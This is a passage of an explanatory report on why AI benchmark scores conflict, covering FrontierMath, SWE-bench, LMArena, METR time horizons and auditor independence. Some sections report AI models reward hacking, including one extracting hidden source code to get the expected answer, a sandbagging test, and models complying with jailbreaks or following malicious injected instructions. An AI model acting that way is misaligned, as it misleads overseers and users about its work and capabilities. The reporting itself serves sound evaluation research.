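The other dispute concerned an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the hospital software company Epic. Epic's figures implied that 76% to 83% of the time, a patient who developed sepsis would have a higher score than one who did not. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked 38,455 hospital stays and got 63%. At the alert threshold they used, the tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool. The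 two sides had also defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying partly on billing codes. In 2022, the outside test led Epic to revise the model and adopt a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, although no one had the authority to order either change. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and software checks it, so the correctness of an answer is unlikely to be disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024.

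According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but could not show the problems and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received this only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more.

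The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, a developer that can see the problems can try different prompts and settings on them and keep those that work best. The held-out set would have helped test for this, but Epoch was still finalising that set when it published its clarification, after the o3 announcement.

In that announcement, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath in a test the company ran itself. The following month, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment that Epoch had not yet independently verified the figure. The economist Paul Romer quotes the comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

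The first chance to compare results came with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, and called the numbers provisional. Epoch's own run gave 11%. OpenAI released the full o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published a score of about 10% for it, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3*.

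### Why 25% became 10%

Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. If a model scores *p* on *n* problems, the standard error of the score, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

OpenAI may have used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points. The observed gap of 15 points is about four times that, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. For o3-mini, the gap of 21 points is more than five standard errors.

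Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the discrepancy may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, more compute during the test, or the smaller set of problems. Once OpenAI released o3, a change of model became another possible reason.

The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, and Epoch's 10% on 290 is 29. If all 180 came from the same base set of 300, Epoch's run was missing at most ten of them, the ones it later made public. Even if all 29 of Epoch's correct answers were among OpenAI's 180 problems and o3 also solved all ten public ones, the total would be only 39, or 22%. A realistic overlap would explain far less of the gap. This calculation ignores variation between runs, but the standard errors show that this variation is small compared with the gap.

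There is better evidence that extra computing produced the higher scores. OpenAI's December chart showed two bars for o3, at about 7% and 25%. *o3*, an online post from the time of the announcement, took the lower bar to be a single attempt and noted that OpenAI had not explained the higher one. Glazer later confirmed that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and said that Epoch did not know what the higher ones meant. But he had read the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and try other approaches. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model.

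If the lower bars are the fair comparison, OpenAI had already published a figure for o3 that agreed with Epoch's, since the gap between 7% and 10% is only about 1.2 standard errors. But the higher figure became the headline.

Epoch's limit on how much text a model could process per problem may have lowered o3-mini's score in its test, widening the gap between OpenAI's 32% and Epoch's 11%. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to one million tokens, because models were increasingly reaching it. Access to Python does not explain the gap, because Epoch's setup also let models run Python code.

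OpenAI did change the model, but how this affected its FrontierMath results is uncertain. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, had tested a preview of o3 on them in December. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that the o3 released in April was a different model, adjusted for use in products, and that the preview had used more computing power than customers could get. The preview scored 76% on the puzzles with a modest number of attempts and 88% with a very large number. The public version scored 53% at medium effort.

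Those results do not separate the effect of the model from that of the computing, and the preview's training had included puzzles from the public part of ARC-AGI-1. They do give a rough idea of how much computing alone can raise a score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview's two scores came from 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle, and the second run used about 172 times as much computing. With the same model, the second run scored 12 points higher. A change of version is also a less natural explanation for o3-mini, since OpenAI published the 32% when it released the model.

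OpenAI's and Epoch's results still differ in how much success varied with difficulty. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest problems in the base set, barely below its overall rate. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former mathematics olympiad medallist, points out that Epoch found a much higher success rate on the easiest tier than on the other two. Epoch tested the model at medium reasoning effort and OpenAI at high, so extra computing may have helped most on hard problems. The two problem sets may also have differed in difficulty. Results for each problem would show which explanation is right.

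OpenAI could measure how much each of these causes contributed to the gap by running the preview and the released model on the same problems, each in its own harness and in Epoch's, with the same limits on computing. Only OpenAI had everything needed for this experiment. Until someone runs it, the most defensible reading is that 25% describes a configuration OpenAI could run in its laboratory and 10% describes the product customers could use. A government trying to anticipate what models will soon be able to do has reason to prefer the 25% figure, while a customer has reason to prefer the 10% figure.

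### FrontierMath in 2026

OpenAI still has privileged access to FrontierMath, but Epoch can now test whether that access matters. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the base set, known as Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and has never seen the other 20.

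If access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do worse on the problems Epoch holds out. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those the company had never seen, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would cause. Epoch judged neither difference statistically significant, and a standard exact test gives the Tier 4 difference a p-value of about 0.07.

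With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the check can't reliably distinguish a gap smaller than about 15 points from chance. The result therefore makes a large advantage unlikely for this model but doesn't rule out a small one. It also can't show how OpenAI used its access in December 2024.

Epoch also found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and released a second version on 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors probably lowered scores in both OpenAI's and Epoch's earlier runs, so they do not explain well why the two sets of results differed.

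By September, the dispute over 25% was only of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the new Tier 4. More precisely, the score is 97.6%, or 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. When scores are that high, a test can hardly distinguish one leading model from another.

OpenAI's comparison with other models was less stable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The Tier 4 score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model, harness and run. On 41 problems, each answer is worth 2.4 points, so the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The standard error of a score of 83% is about 6 points. Chance could produce changes this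 large, but a reader who saw only one copy of the page could not have known that the score varied this much.

### Scoring repeated attempts

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an evaluator who allows several attempts has to decide how to combine the results. The usual choices are to average the attempts' scores, count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, score only the most common answer, or require every attempt to succeed.

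Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the chance of at least one success is 57%. The same calculation gives very different scores under other rules:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of eight correct | More than half correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.04% | almost 0% |
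| 60% | 99.9% | 59% | 1.7% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99.5% | 43% |

Taking a vote among a model's repeated answers to a question raises its score if the model is usually right and lowers it if the model is usually wrong. Evaluators often accept the most common answer even without a majority, so a correct answer that appears only 10% of the time can win if each wrong answer appears less often.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because some problems suit a model better than others. OpenAI reported that o3-mini without tools solved about 9% of problems with one attempt and 20% with eight. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every problem, eight would have solved about 54%. At the extreme, a model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest would score 10% under every rule.

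In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems when Epoch ran it through the web application and six in Epoch's usual harness. Across the two runs, it solved eight different problems, four of them both times. From these results, an evaluator could report 13% for a single attempt, 17% for success in either run, or 8% for success in both.

The right rule depends on how the answers will be used. Counting any success makes sense if the user can easily recognise a correct answer, as a mathematician can with software that checks proofs. A user with no such check would not know which of the eight answers to trust, so the 57% would mean little. A vote needs no answer key but takes eight attempts instead of one. Someone who relies on the model for unattended work may need it to succeed every time.

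That last requirement matters even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, described earlier, the best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% under this requirement. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score 78% with just two tries at each of a question's four variants. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on certain questions. A buyer could use that information, which a single average leaves out, to avoid giving a model the kinds of question it gets wrong.

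### Missing tasks on SWE-bench Verified

Laboratories often report results under the same benchmark name without running the same test. For years, developers counted different numbers of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 for o3 and o4-mini because it had validated only those on its own infrastructure. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and all 500 for its next generation of models. Separately, OpenAI found in 2026 that some of the benchmark's tasks were faulty and that models had memorized some of the answers.

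In August 2025, OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks left it unclear whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 had the higher score. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude on the full set of 500 tasks, and two days later OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 of them, or about 357 solved. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been 71% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve at least 16 of them to beat Claude, and at its usual success rate it would have solved about 17.

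A range like this one is a simple way to report a score when some results are missing. Epoch faced a similar problem on FrontierMath, where technical errors kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from completing 21 of 290 problems. Epoch counted those problems as wrong, reported a score of 10%, and stated how many there were, so readers could work out that the score could not have exceeded about 17%. Epoch later reran the model without the errors.

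Tools and the number of attempts affected scores more than the missing tasks did. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a publicly available harness, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on its 489 tasks in an ordinary run. The score rose to 70.3% when the system made several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a separate model to choose among the rest. Later that year, Anthropic's main figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 77.2%, averaged over ten runs, and its figure with several parallel attempts was 82%.

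Developers generally disclosed these choices, though often in footnotes, so an outsider could tell that two scores were not comparable. Converting one score into the other would have required running both models on the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts, or obtaining the result for every task.

### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. There is no answer key, so the success metric is what visitors prefer.

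In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. The tested version, which the announcement described as an "experimental chat version", was not the one Meta had released for download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked about 32nd.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, which included long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

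The factual part of this dispute was easy to settle because LMArena could show both versions to the same kind of voters. Voters probably did prefer the experimental version, but its rating did not support any claim about the model that developers could download.

At the end of the month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader challenge in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena let developers test unreleased models anonymously without having to publish every result. The researchers argued that this let a few large companies pick their best score. To show how much luck was involved, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, training a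 model on such data more than doubled its success rate on a related automated test. The researchers asked LMArena to limit the number of private variants and stop developers from withdrawing scores.

LMArena replied that private testing was open to any developer and that its policy on it had been public for more than a year. It argued that testing several variants helps companies release the one people like best, and that it would make no sense to list models nobody can use. It disputed several of the paper's figures. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated differences between a company's variants as luck when some variants really are better, and that the training experiment had used an automated judge instead of human voters. But it agreed to some of the paper's suggestions, including a change in how it chose which models to show.

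A rough calculation helps separate the two sides' points. If 27 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of each rating is about 6 points, and the highest-rated variant will on average be rated about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high. That advantage is due to luck and would fade as new votes came in after release, which supports LMArena. But if the variants differ in how well they please voters, choosing the best one gives a lasting advantage to any company able to test 27, and rewards whatever pleases voters, whether or not the answers are more accurate.

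How many variants each company tested is a factual question that LMArena's records could settle. LMArena also had the authority to decide whether the rules of the contest should allow a company to test so many privately, but it depended on the cooperation of the companies it ranked.

### Conflicting agent scores in September 2026

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026, and each published a table comparing its own with the others. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that the tables gave different scores for the same models on the same tests of AI agents:

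| Model and test | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

In the first two rows, Meta credited both of its rivals with much higher scores than Anthropic had, so bias against competitors is not a good explanation for those rows. Marie attributes the discrepancies to differences in benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Anthropic and Meta agreed that Opus 5 was ahead of Sol on AutomationBench. But a buyer who took Sol's score from Meta's table and Opus 5's from Anthropic's would have concluded that Sol was far ahead.

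Such mixing was common. Google and Meta both said they had taken some competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from the competitors themselves. Marie does not object to reusing a score if the source is clear and the test is the same. The danger is that a company may spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model, then compare the result with an old score for a competitor's model.

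GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, are a clearer case because one organisation, the nonprofit ARC Prize, ran both setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep written notes. The best score was 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. At high reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second.

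Many reports then compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should have been compared with 62.7%. TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake in its own coverage. Astra's improvement was very large by either comparison.

ARC Prize did not call either number wrong and undertook to publish both with labels. It explained that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. It also released the scores at all six levels of reasoning effort, which help explain a change in OpenAI's publicity. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on this test, the score ARC Prize lists for maximum effort. The published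 announcement gave 99.9%, the score for high effort and the best of the six. OpenAI noted on its page that its scores were the highest at any effort level.

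## Separate estimates of what AI agents can do

An auditor who doubts a developer's score can build its own test instead of repeating the developer's, and measure something the developer never reported. The best-known example is the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. The auditor and the developer can then both report correct numbers and still disagree about what the agent can do.

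### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on well over a hundred tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial of the task.

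The agent then attempts every task six times. Software scores the runs, and METR's reviewers check any that look like reward hacking. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

odds of success = (*H*/*t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the length of the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are even.

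If *H* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent's odds of success are four to one on a two-hour task, an 80% chance, and one to two on a 16-hour task, a 33% chance. Its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours, so two parties using the same curve could quote horizons that differ by a factor of four.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. An agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

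### How far the estimate can move

METR estimates its margin of error by resampling its results and refitting the curve. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide partly because the suite has few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long people need for those. The model also solved most of the suite, which left few failures for estimating where its success rate drops to half.

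The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task pool in January, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for horizons, measured from 2024 onwards, fell from 109 days to 89.

METR's method treats the time a person takes on each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's evidence is firmer on how fast agents are improving than on how good any one agent is.

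Even a correct time horizon can mislead readers who assume that every doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

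A developer could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered one range of task lengths, that many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests, and that their descriptions were public. Practising on similar contests would be legitimate training under every definition of contamination except the broadest.

### Six hours or thirteen

GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours counting every success the scorer accepted. METR's reviewers found that the model had achieved some of those successes by reward hacking. Excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours, according to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators.

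Both figures come from the same runs and the same curve, so neither is an error. The higher one describes how long a task can be before the agent fails to pass an automatic check by any means, which anyone who relies on such checks to catch bad work needs to know. The lower one describes how long a task can be before the agent fails to do the work as intended, which is what a paying customer needs to know.

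Neither figure shows what the agent could have done without cheating. Suppose that in ten runs an agent succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. The agent might have been able to solve all three of the tasks it cheated on honestly, or none of them. The evaluator could find out by closing the loopholes in those tasks and running them again.

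The choice had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 6 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
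| Discard | not given | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | about 13 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit in the second row exceeds five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a neutral party applying that rule would have chosen 11.3 hours. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so a rule fixed beforehand can settle which figure counts even when that figure is weak evidence of what the model can do.

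### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

METR warns that its test suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and the leading models are now too capable for it. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on these tests, past trends and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

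METR's latest assessments rely on fewer tests and more kinds of evidence. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results software can check. The main evidence was one task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

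Later that month METR published new measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, a model designs an evaluation, which METR's researchers then grade. The staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even so, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

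Models are still improving on the METR tasks that software can score. METR added others, such as designing an evaluation, which is hard enough to show a difference between models and people. METR's staff must use their judgement to grade it, though, and a developer could dispute that grade more easily than a failed software test.

### Harness and budget

A developer can accept an auditor's tasks and still object to how the auditor ran its model. OpenAI says that for claims about what a model can do, avoidable weak elicitation is "a measurement failure". It cites GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which condenses the record of a long session so that the model keeps what it needs. An evaluator using a harness without compaction would have measured a weaker agent than the one an attacker could build. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators for at least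 a baseline run in Codex.

An auditor who wants to compare models has a good reason not to let each developer choose its own harness, because a difference in scores may then come from the harness rather than the model. OpenAI accepts this, and cites METR's time horizons as an appropriate use of a fixed setup. When METR moved to new testing software, it retested models on it so that their scores would remain comparable. METR still allows some flexibility, since it tries out harnesses, sometimes including Codex, on a small separate set of tasks before the main test.

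The two sides therefore disagree more about what a reader may conclude from a score than about method. Scores from a shared harness can be used to compare models, but they are weak evidence that a model can do no better. An evaluator with enough time can run both setups and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

The token budget raises the same problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, described earlier, a tenfold increase in the token limit improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI argues that when performance is still rising at the highest limit tested, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do and should be labeled as one.

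More computing also costs more, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $200 each costs $4,000 per success. A business would probably hire a person instead, but a criminal group might consider that price cheap. If the 59% were a rise in the rate of complete successes, and every run used its full budget, each success would cost about 6.3 times as much at the higher limit. The sensible budget depends on whose behaviour the evaluator wants to predict, and the parties can agree on that before the test.

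### When a developer wants a low score

Developers usually benefit from high scores, which attract customers and investors. But some have promised stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated capability threshold. For them, a high score can mean delay and expense, so they have a reason to prefer a small budget, a plain harness and strict scoring.

An evaluator can't use the same "conservative" scoring rule for both customer claims and safety thresholds. Counting reward-hacked runs as failures protects customers from exaggerated claims. At a safety threshold, however, the same rule could hide a dangerous ability. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours.

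METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had broken down, it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR did not reach it fully independently of OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

Developers also have some control over what auditors publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the review covered only confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define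 the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and states that payment never depends on the result.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the tests before METR approved the text. METR (2026) said the tests were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Nobody outside Anthropic had judged whether the model crossed such a threshold.

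A model might also score low on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In a test that OpenAI describes, the safety organisation Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove the ability. It still answered essentially every question correctly. But in 52% of those runs, compared with none in the control condition, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it believed the stakes were real.

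### Anthropic's twofold threshold

In late 2026, Anthropic and an outside reader of the evidence disagreed about whether the company had already crossed one of its own thresholds, "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy defines this as progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In the filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

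Days later, METR published an investigation conducted inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings: capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who spoke for herself and had not worked on the study, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

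The two positions are close, and METR's numbers don't settle which is right, because the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the interval extends well to either side. The rule is also unclear about whether AI must account for the whole doubling. If progress doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2 times its former level. Nor is it clear how sure Anthropic must be before the rule applies.

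Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is where a second reviewer would be most useful.

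### OpenAI's lower figures

At OpenAI, the figures from inside the company were lower than the outside estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
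|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the October figures, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In June, METR's standard method had already given a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that METR-based forecasts of agents' time horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models. Naam takes this gap as evidence that the forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. However, Naam took the forecast horizons from projections that convert scores on another index into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may be error in the conversion.

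The two kinds of figure also measure task time differently. METR times people who are new to a task. OpenAI's times are estimates of human effort on its own projects, and someone who knows the code may need two hours for work that would take a newcomer eight. They also define success differently. METR's original tasks have clear automatic checks, while OpenAI asked whether a person had to step in. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible. METR could test the first explanation by timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks.

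An AI agent's measured success probably depends more on the kind of work than on who measures it. Epoch AI, an outside organization, tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI's own results ranged from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

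That variation helps explain an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's statements. OpenAI announced in September, in an earlier post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can do such tasks and still fail at most half-day tasks when nobody helps. A customer who heard only about the research intern would probably expect more than the figures for unassisted work support.

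### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The auditor can have interests of its own. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks and found that the American ones performed better. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions they encountered during a task.

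The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political hit piece and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data.

Hartford's objection applies more to Lutnick's conclusion than to CAISI's measurements. A model can be easy to hijack without containing a backdoor, and a company choosing an agent would want to know how often hijacking succeeds. But CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so its results don't show how well a business could protect the models with its own filters. The fairest comparison would be with other models that anyone can download.

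CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. This metric is open to dispute because a US agency chose the narratives and decided which answers were misleading. A neutral party could repeat the count, but it would first need a list of narratives that both sides accepted, preferably including some that the US government favours.

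### When graders disagree

Open-ended tasks need a grader, and graders disagree. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked experts with doctorates to judge 300 AI-written solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts looked for solutions that replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically for the answer. They flagged 45.9% of the solutions in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. The researchers had deliberately included many suspect solutions, so these rates are not typical.

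A panel of three AI models then judged the same solutions by majority vote. It flagged 32.4% of them, close to the experts' 35.2%, but often not the same ones. It did not flag 40 of the 103 solutions that the experts had flagged, and it flagged 32 of the 190 that they had cleared. The panel and the experts agreed on 75% of verdicts. A panel that flagged the same share at random would have agreed with the experts on 55%. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreements may be due to expert mistakes.

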